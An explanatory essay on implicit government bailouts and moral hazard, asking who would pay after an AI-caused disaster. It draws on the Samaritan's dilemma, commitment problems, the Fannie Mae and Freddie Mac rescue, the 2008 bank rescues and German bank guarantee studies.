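# Implicit Government Bailouts After AI Catastrophes

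## Why governments pay for losses they never promised to cover

Governments often cover disaster losses that no law or contract obliged them to cover. They send money to people who lost homes or businesses, lend to companies that would otherwise close, and sometimes take over a failing firm. When people count on such payments, economists call this an implicit guarantee or bailout. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that usually brings such payments, but people in and around the industry already discuss who would pay for one.

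On October 17, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen said nuclear plants may be quite safe, but the government insures them because people worry about them anyway. Altman answered that once something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", "whether or not they are on paper", and pointed to past financial crises. He expected AI to get that big, but he did not expect the government to write the policies. Cowen called last resort "inevitable" and said he worried that the government would become the insurer of first resort. Altman said he didn't want that either.

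An insurer of last resort pays what remains after private insurance and the company's own money have run out, while an insurer of first resort writes the policies and pays from the start. Cowen's nuclear example is closer to last resort. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a meltdown's cost and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The government steps in only after that, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents.

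Unlike the nuclear scheme, the arrangement Altman had in mind is not written down. A *backstop* is a government commitment to pay losses above a set level. With an *explicit backstop*, officials write that commitment and its terms into law or contract before the loss. An *implicit backstop* is only a shared expectation that the government will pay, although no law or contract commits it to. If that expectation proves correct, the result is an *ad hoc rescue*, meaning money, loans or guarantees that the government decides on after the loss. A *bailout* is an ad hoc rescue of a firm or its creditors. Relief to victims is not a bailout, even when officials improvise it.

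Terms matter because they can leave part of the cost with whoever might cause the loss. One common term is a *retention*, the first part of a loss, which the insured party must pay itself. Another is a *risk-based price*, a fee that rises and falls with the payer's own probability of causing a loss. A company that merely expects a rescue has no retention, pays nothing for the protection, and faces no inspection of how it tests its models in return.

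### Who gets the money

Suppose an AI system disables a country's card payments for two weeks. Shops lose sales, some small businesses close, and the company that built the system faces claims worth far more than its assets. The government could compensate the shops. It could lend to the developer, or guarantee its debts, so that hospitals and banks can keep using its other products. Or it could help neither directly and support the wider economy with tax deferrals, wage subsidies and low-interest loans. A government would probably do some of each, and newspapers would probably call all of it a bailout.

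Relief to victims, rescue of the firm at fault, and support for the wider economy weaken different people's reasons for taking care. *Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Rescuing the developer creates moral hazard for the developer and also for lenders, who might otherwise have scrutinized it more closely. Relief to the shops doesn't reduce what the developer owes in legal claims, unless the government also takes over the claims or caps them. But it gives shopkeepers a reason to skip insurance. This is *charity hazard*, moral hazard that comes from expecting free aid rather than from insurance one has paid for.

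Unlike other kinds of support, support for the wider economy may have little direct effect on the developer's incentives, and it can make a bailout less likely. A government that has already protected hospitals, banks and payrolls has less to fear from letting the developer fail.

Charity hazard can affect firms as well as households. Trout (2025) uses the term for any firm whose possible losses shrink because it may get a bailout or subsidy. The paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is a legal analysis of insurance for *frontier AI developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It separately lists being *judgment-proof*, a distortion that looks much the same but doesn't require government involvement. A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets can pay, so the excess doesn't deter it. A developer worth $100 billion,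 for example, has no financial reason to treat a $1 trillion accident differently from a $200 billion one.

### A catastrophe or a crash

Most of the public argument about bailing out AI companies concerns a collapse in AI investment rather than an AI catastrophe. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that lets companies finance data center chips (quoted by Senator Warren's office, 2026). She soon took back the word "backstop". David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, then wrote that "There will be no federal bailout for AI" (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, TechCrunch). He reasoned that the US had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that taxpayers should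 not rescue companies that make bad business decisions (*Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

Warren, in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, was still concerned that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for government guarantees and that its debt-financed partnerships might have created risk for the whole economy. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, thought the comparison with banks was wrong because technology companies fail all the time and none is too big to fail. By August 2026 the debate had moved on to public ownership, as in Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

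All of these people were arguing about a company that runs out of investors, but an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought shares in the company. Altman made this distinction in the same post. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide*, he accepted the state as insurer of last resort for catastrophic risks, such as a nation-scale cyberattack, but rejected it as a financier of private construction.

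Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout also applies much better to a crash than to a catastrophe. Four surviving competitors can take over a failed company's customers, but they can't compensate the people it harmed. If the accident has scared customers or regulators away from the whole technology, the competitors may be in trouble themselves. A disaster could also set off a crash, and a developer whose market value has collapsed has less money to pay damages.

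### The Samaritan's dilemma

Why would a government pay when it has promised nothing, or has even promised not to? The economist James Buchanan gave one answer in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". It turns on a two-player game, which Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan’s dilemma*, restates with these payoffs:

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
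| **Samaritan helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Samaritan refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the Samaritan's ranking of that outcome and the second is the recipient's, with 4 the best. The Samaritan prefers to help whether the recipient works more (4 against 2) or less (3 against 1). The recipient knows this and does better by working less when help is certain, so the pair end up in the top right cell. The Samaritan would prefer the top left cell, but the only way to encourage more work is to threaten to refuse help, and carrying out that threat would hurt the Samaritan too.

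Buchanan's central concern was how hard it is for the helper to refuse, according to a historical column in ProMarket, an economics publication. Refusing means watching someone go without now in return for better behavior later, and Buchanan thought modern people had lost the "strategic courage" to accept that trade. Some politicians have accepted it, such as President Grover Cleveland, who in 1887 vetoed a bill to help victims of a drought in Texas. A president today would probably not do the same.

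The table shows what Buchanan called the active version, in which the Samaritan wants to help even a hard-working recipient. Few finance ministries feel that way about technology companies, so his passive version seems closer to a bailout. In that version, the Samaritan would rather keep the money if the recipient makes an effort, but gives in if the recipient doesn't. Sescon finds two stable outcomes in that game, effort without aid and aid without effort. Because a company chooses its precautions long before the government chooses whether to pay, in practice the company chooses the outcome.

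In reply to Buchanan, *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* proves that the outcome is efficient once the Samaritan is altruistic enough, meaning no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Both are content, so it is "not a dilemma at all". That may be fair for two people, but a bailout also involves the taxpayers who fund it and the people the accident hurt. A minister and a chief executive can both be happy with a deal that leaves everyone else worse off.

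Sescon makes the narrower objection that help reduces effort only when it substitutes for effort. A farming household given more food than it lacks may work fewer hours, but one with idle land may work more if it is given a tractor and training. Similarly, a check after a flood replaces an insurance payout, while a grant toward raising a house off the ground goes only to people who raise their houses.

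The size of the expected aid also affects whether a recipient buys protection. *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, a World Bank working paper by Clarke and Wren-Lewis (2016), models a recipient who may suffer a loss and can pay for protection in advance. Benefactors who care about the recipient decide on aid afterwards. In effect, they top the recipient up to a fixed floor, which is higher the more they care. Because the floor is the same however imprudent the recipient has been, buying a little protection only saves the benefactors money. The recipient therefore either buys enough protection to need no aid or buys none.

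If the benefactors care little, the minimum they would provide is too low to rely on, so the recipient buys protection. If they care a great deal, they would have promised enough aid to make protection unnecessary even if they could commit in advance, so their inability to commit changes nothing. The expectation of aid leads to too little protection only when they care a moderate amount. A government known to be stingy might therefore pay out occasionally without making anyone careless.

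### The commitment problem

A government could escape the dilemma by binding itself to refuse, but it usually can't. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. The government would gain by promising before a disaster that it won't offer a rescue, but once disaster strikes it prefers to offer one, so nobody believes the promise.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain to show why a government may protect people it never promised to protect. Suppose society is best off with no houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their considerable cost. If people were certain the government would never build the levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know it will, so unless a law forbids building on the flood plain, they build houses there, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees.

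Nobody in this story is stupid, and Kydland and Prescott are explicit that the trouble is not short-sightedness. Their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. They call a policy *consistent* if in each period it is the best choice, given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Then they show, with just two periods, that a consistent policy is generally not the best plan. A policymaker in the second period takes first-period decisions as fixed, because by then they are. The best plan would have counted one more term:

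*(effect of second-period policy on first-period decisions) × (effect of those decisions on welfare)*

The consistent policy and the best plan are the same only when this product is zero. It isn't zero on the flood plain, because people build houses there when they expect levees, and putting houses in the path of a flood is expensive. For a bailout, the first factor is how much an expected rescue changes a company's precautions, and the second is how much those precautions were worth.

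Governments do sometimes keep promises of this kind, as with patents, Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but few people would seriously propose abolishing patents for that reason, because inventors would anticipate this and have less reason to invent. Part of the reason the commitment holds for patents but fails on flood plains may be that a patent holder can go to court, while hardly anyone can sue a government for rescuing a company that it said it would let fail.

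The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as one kind of rule and contrasts it with rules that fix in advance different responses to different circumstances. An explicit backstop is a rule of the second kind, but it does not remove the commitment problem. Clarke and Wren-Lewis point out that a benefactor has to commit to giving no more than she promised, even when people turn out worse off than anyone expected. A government that sets a ceiling on its backstop faces the same problem when losses exceed the ceiling.

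### A rescue in numbers

Even a small expectation of rescue can be enough to change a developer's decision about precautions. Suppose a developer can spend $3 billion to remove a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it $40 billion. Without the precautions, its expected loss is $4 billion, so it would pay for them if it had to bear the full loss.

If the developer instead expects a 50% chance that the government will cover the whole loss, its expected loss drops to $2 billion. That is less than the $3 billion the precautions would cost, so it skips them. At a 25% chance of rescue, its expected loss would be exactly $3 billion, so any higher chance makes skipping the precautions cheaper. At 50%, the developer saves $1 billion on average by skipping them, while taxpayers expect to pay $2 billion. Together they are $1 billion worse off, before counting harm to anyone else.

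Suppose refusing a rescue would cost the rest of the economy $60 billion in half of the possible disasters, because hospitals and payment networks run on the developer's systems, and $20 billion in the other half. If a rescue costs $40 billion, the government will pay for one only when refusing would cost more, which is half the time. The $3 billion of precautions doesn't affect this decision, because after the disaster it is too late to take them. A minister who had promised not to rescue the developer would still face the same costs.

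If the government could bind itself to its promise, the developer would take precautions, and the disaster and its $60 billion loss would not happen. Real precautions, however, leave some risk. If they cut the chance of disaster from 11% to 1%, the developer's reasoning is unchanged, since the difference is still ten percentage points. But the disaster can still happen, and in half of those cases the government must keep its promise even though breaking it would cost $20 billion less. The developer can work this out, so the promise doesn't deter it from skipping precautions.

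The conclusion here depends mostly on the $60 billion, which is also the number most open to doubt for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)*, a study of liability for AI harm across borders, argues that government delay or inaction after an AI incident may be less catastrophic, and action less urgent, than in a pandemic or a financial crisis. That seems right for many incidents. If a faulty medical model injures thousands of patients over several years, courts have time to sort out who owes what, and the case for keeping the developer in business is weak. It seems less right for the failure of a system that banks use every minute, because officials might have only days to decide, as they did with some large banks in 2008.

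The example also assumes that a rescue covers all of the developer's losses, but a government can keep a company's services running and pay its creditors while the shareholders lose everything. The owners then still have good reason to want the precautions. A company can also be careless without expecting a rescue. If the developer in the example had only $25 billion in assets, it could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $2.5 billion, and it would skip the precautions even if it were certain that the government would refuse to help.

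For each past disaster, we therefore need to ask separately whether the government paid without having promised to, and whether people changed their behavior beforehand because they expected it to pay. Budgets and statutes usually show whether the government paid. Expectations are harder to establish, because the evidence is in what lenders charged, who bought insurance and where people built, and each of these can have several causes. For example, a family may go without flood insurance because they are counting on federal aid, or because they think the river will never rise that high.

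## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a guarantee denied in writing and then honoured

Economists had quantified the expected rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac years before it happened in 2008, which makes the case unusually well documented. Both are US mortgage companies that Congress created but private shareholders own. They buy mortgages from banks and other lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves, and the lenders can use the money to make new loans. They bundle some of these mortgages into securities and sell them to investors, promising, for a fee, to make up any payments that borrowers miss. They keep other mortgages and borrow the money to pay for them. By September 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015).

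Officially, only the companies backed their securities. *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 study by Lucas and Phaup for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), quotes a typical Fannie Mae prospectus that described the securities as "not guaranteed by the United States". Treasury Secretary John Snow told Congress much the same thing twice in the autumn of 2003. Passmore's *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005) reports that most buyers still thought the government stood behind the debt.

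### Why investors discounted the disclaimer

The government treated the two companies differently from any other firm with private shareholders. They had federal charters, paid no state or local income tax, and did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federally chartered banks could hold unlimited amounts of the companies' debt, and the Treasury could lend each company up to $2.25 billion.

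That credit line was tiny beside the $643 billion that Fannie Mae owed at the end of 2000. It could not have saved creditors in a real crisis, but it signalled government support. Lucas and Phaup suggest that investors may have read the exemptions similarly, reasoning that the government would not have waived rules that protect people from risky securities if these securities were risky. Investors also had precedent for expecting help, since the government had twice helped troubled government-sponsored lenders. As the companies grew, it became harder to imagine the government letting them fail.

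Congress never voted on how large this benefit should be. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 2000 that its size depended on what investors believed and on how much debt the companies chose to issue, so a company could get more of the subsidy by borrowing more.

### Measuring the expectation

A lender who expects the government to rescue a borrower will accept a lower interest rate. Economists can therefore compare what Fannie Mae paid to borrow with what a private firm of similar financial strength paid, and treat the gap as the value of government backing.

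The hard part is finding the similar firm. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, had judged that the two companies would rate AA-minus without government support, so Lucas and Phaup used bonds from 70 large financial firms rated AA or A. On long-term debt, the government-sponsored lenders paid 47 basis points less than these firms (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). On short-term debt, Lucas and Phaup put the advantage at 15 basis points. About 80% of the debt was effectively long-term, so the average advantage was:

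*0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 15 ≈ 41 basis points*

That is a saving of about $4.1 million a year on every $1 billion borrowed. Because a low rate lasts as long as the loan does, Lucas and Phaup added up the savings each year's new business would bring over the life of the mortgages and discounted them to present value. They did the same for the mortgage securities, using an estimated advantage of 30 basis points, and added the value of the tax and regulatory exemptions. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together, the subsidy in 2000 came to $10.6 billion.

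To estimate how much of this subsidy reached home buyers, Lucas and Phaup compared interest rates on mortgages above and below the legal limit on the size of loan the companies could buy, which was $252,700 for a single-family home in 2000. Rates were about 22 basis points higher above the limit. After a small correction for subsidies to other lenders, they concluded that the companies lowered mortgage rates by 25 basis points.

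Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found almost the same advantage on debt but a much smaller benefit to home buyers. People who take out very large mortgages differ from other borrowers in ways that also affect their interest rates. After accounting for more of these differences, Passmore estimated that the companies lowered mortgage rates by only about 7 basis points, which saved a typical borrower $63 a year.

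| | Lucas and Phaup | Passmore |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage on debt** | 41 basis points | about 40 basis points |
| **Cut in mortgage rates** | 25 basis points | about 7 basis points |
| **Period of subsidy** | new business in 2000 | existing and future business over 25 years |
| **Total subsidy** | $10.6 billion | $149 billion |
| **Home buyers' share** | $6.7 billion | $33 billion |
| **Shareholders' share** | $3.9 billion | $79 billion, after tax |

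The totals are so far apart mainly because they cover different periods, but the studies also disagree about who benefited. Home buyers got almost two thirds of the subsidy in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study and less than a quarter in Passmore's. The CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put the total subsidy for 2003 at $23 billion, up from $13.6 billion in 2000. Both figures include the Federal Home Loan Banks, a third government-sponsored lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept $6.3 billion of the 2003 subsidy, a third of what the two received.

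These estimates are imprecise. The CBO's estimate of the companies' advantage on debt runs from 26 to 56 basis points within one standard error. Passmore's estimate of the shareholders' gain runs from $53 billion to $106 billion, or 44% to 89% of the companies' market value. Builder's *Faulty Equation* reported that housing and investment analysts attacked the assumptions in an earlier version of his study. The companies also paid for several critiques.

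Some of the objections were weak. Fannie Mae argued that competition forced it to pass on the whole subsidy, and pointed out that it and Freddie Mac held only 22.7% of fixed-rate home mortgages. Lucas and Phaup replied that this figure left out the mortgages inside the securities the companies had guaranteed, and that the total included many loans the companies could not buy or the government already insured. With those corrections, the companies' share was 71%.

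The companies' argument about liquidity is harder to dismiss. Investors pay more for bonds they can sell quickly, and Fannie Mae's were very easy to sell. Lucas and Phaup attribute that to government backing, but some of it may have come from good management, or from the rules that let banks hold so much of the debt. In that case, part of the 41 basis points did not come from an expected rescue.

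Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show how likely investors thought a rescue was, because the gap also depends on how much they would have feared a default without the prospect of one. A safe company with certain backing could have the same gap as a shaky company with doubtful backing.

### Very little capital

Capital is the shareholders' own money, and it works like a retention because it absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. The law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold capital of only 2.5% of the assets on their balance sheets, plus 0.45% of the mortgage securities they guaranteed but other investors held. For $100 billion of those guaranteed mortgages, the requirement was $450 million, so losses of half a percent would exceed it.

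Lenders normally charge a thinly capitalized company more, which gives it a reason to raise capital, but they have much less reason to charge more if they expect the government to cover its debts. Passmore estimates that without the subsidy, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have needed capital of 8% to 10% of their assets, more than double what they had, and would have kept far fewer mortgage securities on their own books. He calls this calculation only suggestive because it assumes they would have come to resemble large banks.

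By mid-2008, after a year of losses, the two companies had $54 billion of capital against about $5.5 trillion of mortgage assets and guarantees, or roughly 1%.

### September 2008

In July 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for power to invest unlimited sums in the companies. He hoped that having this power would calm investors so that he would never need to use it. Congress agreed at the end of the month, but the companies' position kept getting worse. On September 6 their regulator put them into conservatorship, which meant it took over the powers of the directors and shareholders while the companies kept operating. It replaced both chief executives.

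The Treasury promised to cover the difference whenever either company's liabilities exceeded its assets, up to an initial limit of $100 billion per company. In return it received preferred stock paying a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock.

Creditors and holders of the mortgage securities lost nothing. Even holders of subordinated debt, who had agreed to be repaid after other creditors, were paid in full. Frame and colleagues think this may have been a mistake, because losses on that debt would have warned lenders to similar firms. Shareholders lost almost everything. The common shares had traded at around $60 a year earlier and soon fell below $1. Preferred shares fell almost as far, and several community banks that owned them got into financial trouble.

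The government had practical reasons to protect the creditors. Banks, insurers and securities dealers held huge amounts of the debt, and foreign central banks and other official institutions held almost $1 trillion of debt and mortgage securities. Frame and colleagues add that a default could have made investors doubt the government's own debt, because so many people believed the government stood behind the companies. The belief in a guarantee had become one of the reasons to honour it, just as the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain give the government a reason to protect it from floods.

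Investors had not been certain of a rescue, though. On the first trading day after the announcement, the yield on Fannie Mae's five-year debt fell by about 30 basis points relative to Treasury bonds. If investors had been sure that the government would pay, the announcement should have changed the yield very little.

From 2008 to 2011 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew $187.5 billion from the Treasury. By the end of 2014 they had paid it about $225 billion in dividends, partly because a 2012 change to the agreement gave the Treasury nearly all of their profits. Frame and colleagues reject the conclusion that taxpayers therefore came out ahead. A private investor would have demanded a very high return for taking such a risk in 2008, and the companies earned their later profits partly because government support let them borrow cheaply.

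### Did the guarantee cause the risk-taking?

Frame and colleagues write that the companies were bound to fail because of moral hazard from the implicit guarantee and their complete dependence on housing. The evidence supports this explanation better for the companies' lack of capital than for their choice of mortgages.

Investors had believed in the guarantee for decades, and for most of that time the companies lost little money on bad loans. Mortgage quality dropped only later, between 2003 and 2007, when the share of new loans worth at least 90% of the home's value rose from 7% to 16% at Fannie Mae and from 5% to 11% at Freddie Mac. Investors' belief had hardly changed, so it can't explain that timing by itself. Competition probably explains more of it, because investment banks were packaging riskier mortgages and taking business from the two companies in those years. Those banks had no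 federal charters, so reckless mortgage lending didn't require one, although some may have expected a rescue for other reasons.

Housing policy may also help explain the companies' risk-taking. The government required a minimum share of their mortgage purchases to finance homes for low- and moderate-income households, and raised that share from 40% to 55% between 1996 and 2007. Frame and colleagues say this gave the companies political cover to take more risk. Securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, helped the companies meet such goals, but the companies also bought these securities because they looked very profitable. The goals don't explain why the companies held so little capital against those purchases.

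Supervision helps to explain that. Congress had written the low capital minimums into law, so the safety regulator could not change them. The regulator also could not close a failing company, and it depended on Congress for its budget every year. It imposed extra capital requirements after accounting scandals at both companies, but relaxed them in early 2008 so that the companies could support a falling mortgage market.

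Regulators and creditors can both stop a company from running on too little capital, but Congress had weakened the regulator, and the implicit guarantee gave creditors little reason to step in. If either check had worked, the companies would probably have had more capital, but it might not have been enough. Few people expected house prices to fall across the country, and critics had worried mainly about interest rates. Yet about $215 billion of the companies' $266 billion in losses from 2008 to 2011 came from their credit guarantee business, almost all of it from mortgage defaults. Some of the disaster was therefore a forecasting mistake that people who expect no rescue also make.

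### Still under government control

Frame and colleagues describe conservatorship as a temporary fix, but it has lasted more than 18 years. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined the administration would take up the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman urged the administration to move faster and finish by the end of 2027 (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart* that the effort to privatize the companies had collapsed by mid-November. Fannie Mae (2026) reported net income of $4.2 billion for the third quarter, so a lack of profits doesn't explain the delay.

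The guarantee is now partly explicit. In a 2008 contract, the Treasury promised to top up the companies' capital, but it did not directly guarantee each security they sell. The contract also set a quarterly fee for this support. The Treasury waived the fee every time and suspended it in 2012, so the rescue did not put a risk-based price on the guarantee. Home buyers did start paying more, because Fannie Mae's average fee for guaranteeing a new loan tripled between 2009 and 2014, to 63 basis points. Part of that fee now depended on the borrower's credit score and down payment. Congress took 10 basis points of the increase, but used the money to fund a payroll tax cut.

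Investors did not believe the disclaimers on Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's securities, even when a Treasury secretary's testimony supported them, so they are unlikely to believe a politician who says there will be no bailout for AI. But they had specific reasons to disbelieve the government about the two companies. Frontier AI developers have no federal charter to pursue a public mission and no standing credit line at the Treasury, and banks do not hold trillions of dollars of their debt as a supposedly safe asset. Investors would need another reason to expect a rescue, such as hospitals and banks depending on the developers' systems. That expectation would be harder to measure, because there may be no similar companies for comparison that investors expect the government to let fail.

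The losses would be different too. In 2008 the Treasury made sure investors received what the companies had promised them. After an AI catastrophe, many of the people with claims might never have dealt with the developer, and a government could compensate them without protecting the developer's creditors.

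## Large banks from the 2008 rescues to Silicon Valley Bank

Before 2008, lenders also expected the US government to rescue the largest banks, although these banks had neither Fannie Mae's public mission nor its credit line at the Treasury. According to the economist Darrell Duffie, creditors competed to lend to them at low rates because they seemed to believe the government would not let the banks fail. His *Still Too Big to Fail?* (2020) puts the average premium on one-year loans to giant banks at only about 10 basis points over a nearly risk-free rate.

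Lenders expected the government to rescue giant banks because the failure of one would hurt so many other people. Investors could come to expect a rescue of an AI developer for the same reason, so the banks are a closer comparison than the mortgage companies.

### Two rescues and a refusal

In March 2008, lenders stopped renewing their short-term loans to Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had invested heavily in mortgages. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear by lending about $29 billion against mortgage assets whose risk JPMorgan did not want. Bear's shareholders lost most of their money, but its creditors lost nothing.

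Six months later Lehman Brothers, a bigger investment bank, got into similar trouble. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer, found none, and did not lend. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Officials later said the Fed could not legally lend because Lehman had too little collateral. The economist Laurence Ball disputed this in a 2018 book. If the officials were right, the government had no choice, so Lehman's failure is weak evidence that it was willing to refuse a rescue.

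The next day a money market fund, which savers treat much like a bank account, announced that losses on Lehman's debt had pushed the value of its shares below a dollar. Savers rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, and by the end of the week the Treasury had guaranteed them. On the day of the fund's announcement, the Fed also opened an $85 billion credit line for AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. The government later raised its commitment to AIG to as much as $182 billion, according to ProPublica's *AIG*. In October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to buy or guarantee assets. The Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks.

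Nobody can know exactly how much of the damage after September 2008 came from refusing Lehman a loan. House prices had been falling for two years, and AIG had made its own bad bets on mortgages, so some of the damage would have happened even if Lehman had been rescued. But Duffie argues that lenders had been right to expect widespread damage. Nobody had developed a safe way to wind up a large bank, so Lehman's failure was bound to be very expensive and to spread.

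In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) estimate that the bank rescue the government announced in October 2008 raised the value of banks' shares and debts by $130 billion and cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion. They attribute the net gain to a lower chance of bankruptcy, which they think would have destroyed 22% of a bank's total value. For a bank worth $500 billion, that is $110 billion, before counting any harm to its customers or the wider economy. The estimate is rough because it comes from a few banks' market prices during a panic, but it suggests why officials who had just watched Lehman fail did not want another large bank to go bankrupt.

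In the short run, the government's refusal to rescue Lehman seems to have made lenders more confident of future rescues. When bad news lowers a risky firm's share price, the value of its debt normally falls too, but the debt hardly reacts if lenders expect a rescue. Hett and Schmidt found that this response, a form of market discipline, weakened after the Bear Stearns rescue and almost disappeared after Lehman failed, especially at investment banks and large financial institutions. Firms outside finance showed no comparable change. The most likely reason for the decline is that the rescues immediately after Lehman showed lenders that the government would step in once it had seen the effects of letting a large firm fail.

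### Money committed, money paid out and money lost

Estimates of what the 2008 rescues cost vary widely, mostly because people count different things. *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) cites an article that put the government's total commitment at $16.8 trillion and a running tally of payments and receipts that showed a profit of $97 billion.

TARP is the easiest program to follow, because it has ended. Congress authorized $700 billion and later cut the limit to $475 billion, as CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) records. The Treasury paid out $444 billion, and the final cost was $31 billion, according to CBO (2024):

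| TARP money for | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares in banks | $205 billion | gain of $16 billion |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | gain of $8 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | loss of $15 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | loss of $12 billion |
| Homeowners at risk of foreclosure | $31 billion | loss of $31 billion |
| Other programs | $20 billion | gain of $3 billion |
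| **Total** | **$444 billion** | **loss of $31 billion** |

The program for homeowners recovered almost none of its money because it mostly made grants, while the banks repaid what they received and paid dividends on it. A government that compared only the final costs could conclude that rescuing banks is free, unlike helping families.

The table shows a loss on AIG because it counts only TARP money. The U.S. Treasury reports a gain of $22.7 billion because it also counts the Fed's loans and asset purchases, and the AIG shares the government received in return for the Fed's help. Together, the Fed and the Treasury committed at most $182.3 billion and got back $205.0 billion, counting canceled commitments as well as repayments and profits.

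Like the rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, these rescues had a cost even if the government made a profit, and Lucas counts the government's risk as part of that cost. Suppose a government lends $10 billion to a failing bank, with an 80% chance of full repayment and a 20% chance of getting nothing back. Ignoring interest, the loan is worth at most $8 billion, so the government has given away at least $2 billion, even if the bank later repays in full. The true cost is higher because losses are most likely when the economy is weak and taxpayers can least afford them.

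On this basis, Lucas estimates that TARP cost $90 billion and that all the US rescues together cost $498 billion, including $311 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The outcome could easily have been worse. CBO's estimate of the cost of TARP alone reached $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

As with the mortgage companies, creditors got most of the benefit at the time of the rescues, while many shareholders lost nearly everything. But shareholders may already have gained from years of cheap borrowing, as Lucas points out, so their losses in a rescue don't fully undo the benefit of expecting one.

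### Did the safety net make banks riskier?

Cheap borrowing shows what lenders believed, but not whether banks took more risk because of it. Comparing rescued banks with other banks doesn't answer that question, because every rescued bank was already in trouble, possibly from bad luck rather than extra risk.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used data on German banks from 1995 to 2006 to try to determine whether banks' trouble came from bad luck or bad behavior. They estimated how likely each bank was to be rescued if it ran into trouble, then tested whether banks with better prospects of rescue ran into trouble more often. To isolate the effect of expecting a rescue, they used regional political factors that should affect rescues but not how banks lend. For example, rescues were less common around state elections.

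They found that moving from a low expectation of rescue to a high one (a change of two standard deviations) raised a bank's yearly chance of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In an earlier draft, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), which covered 3,517 banks, the low and high expectations were about a 38% and an 89% chance of rescue.

This measure of risk may be flawed because it counted banks as distressed only if they received new capital or had to merge with another bank. A region that rescues banks readily might record more distress even if its banks are no riskier. Dam and Koetter's other measures partly address this problem, because banks that expected a rescue also had more bad loans and a thinner cushion against losses relative to the variability of their earnings. However, there was no significant effect on their core capital ratios.

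The rescue money also came from the banking associations' own insurance funds, not the government, so the German case resembles mutual insurance more than a free bailout. Other banks in the associations had a reason to watch the ones that might need rescuing. But if banks took more risk even under those conditions, a company that expects taxpayers to pay would hardly be more careful.

The draft also reports that supervisory action against a bank's managers, such as limiting their responsibilities or appointing an outside supervisor, weakened the link between expected rescue and risk. Fines weakened it less reliably, and warnings and restrictions on the bank's business had no clear effect.

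Economists had a cleaner test in Germany, where local governments own savings banks and public guarantees covered the banks' debts. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and in 2001 the European Union required Germany to phase out the guarantees for new debt by July 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks before and after the decision. The guarantees ended because of a court case rather than a banking crisis, so a crisis can't explain the change in behavior.

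The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. In the 2010 version, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, the average loan shrank by 17.2%, and the remaining borrowers paid interest rates 46 basis points higher even though they were safer. Banks that were riskier beforehand changed more. Right after the announcement, investors also demanded higher yields on savings banks' bonds, but not on other banks'.

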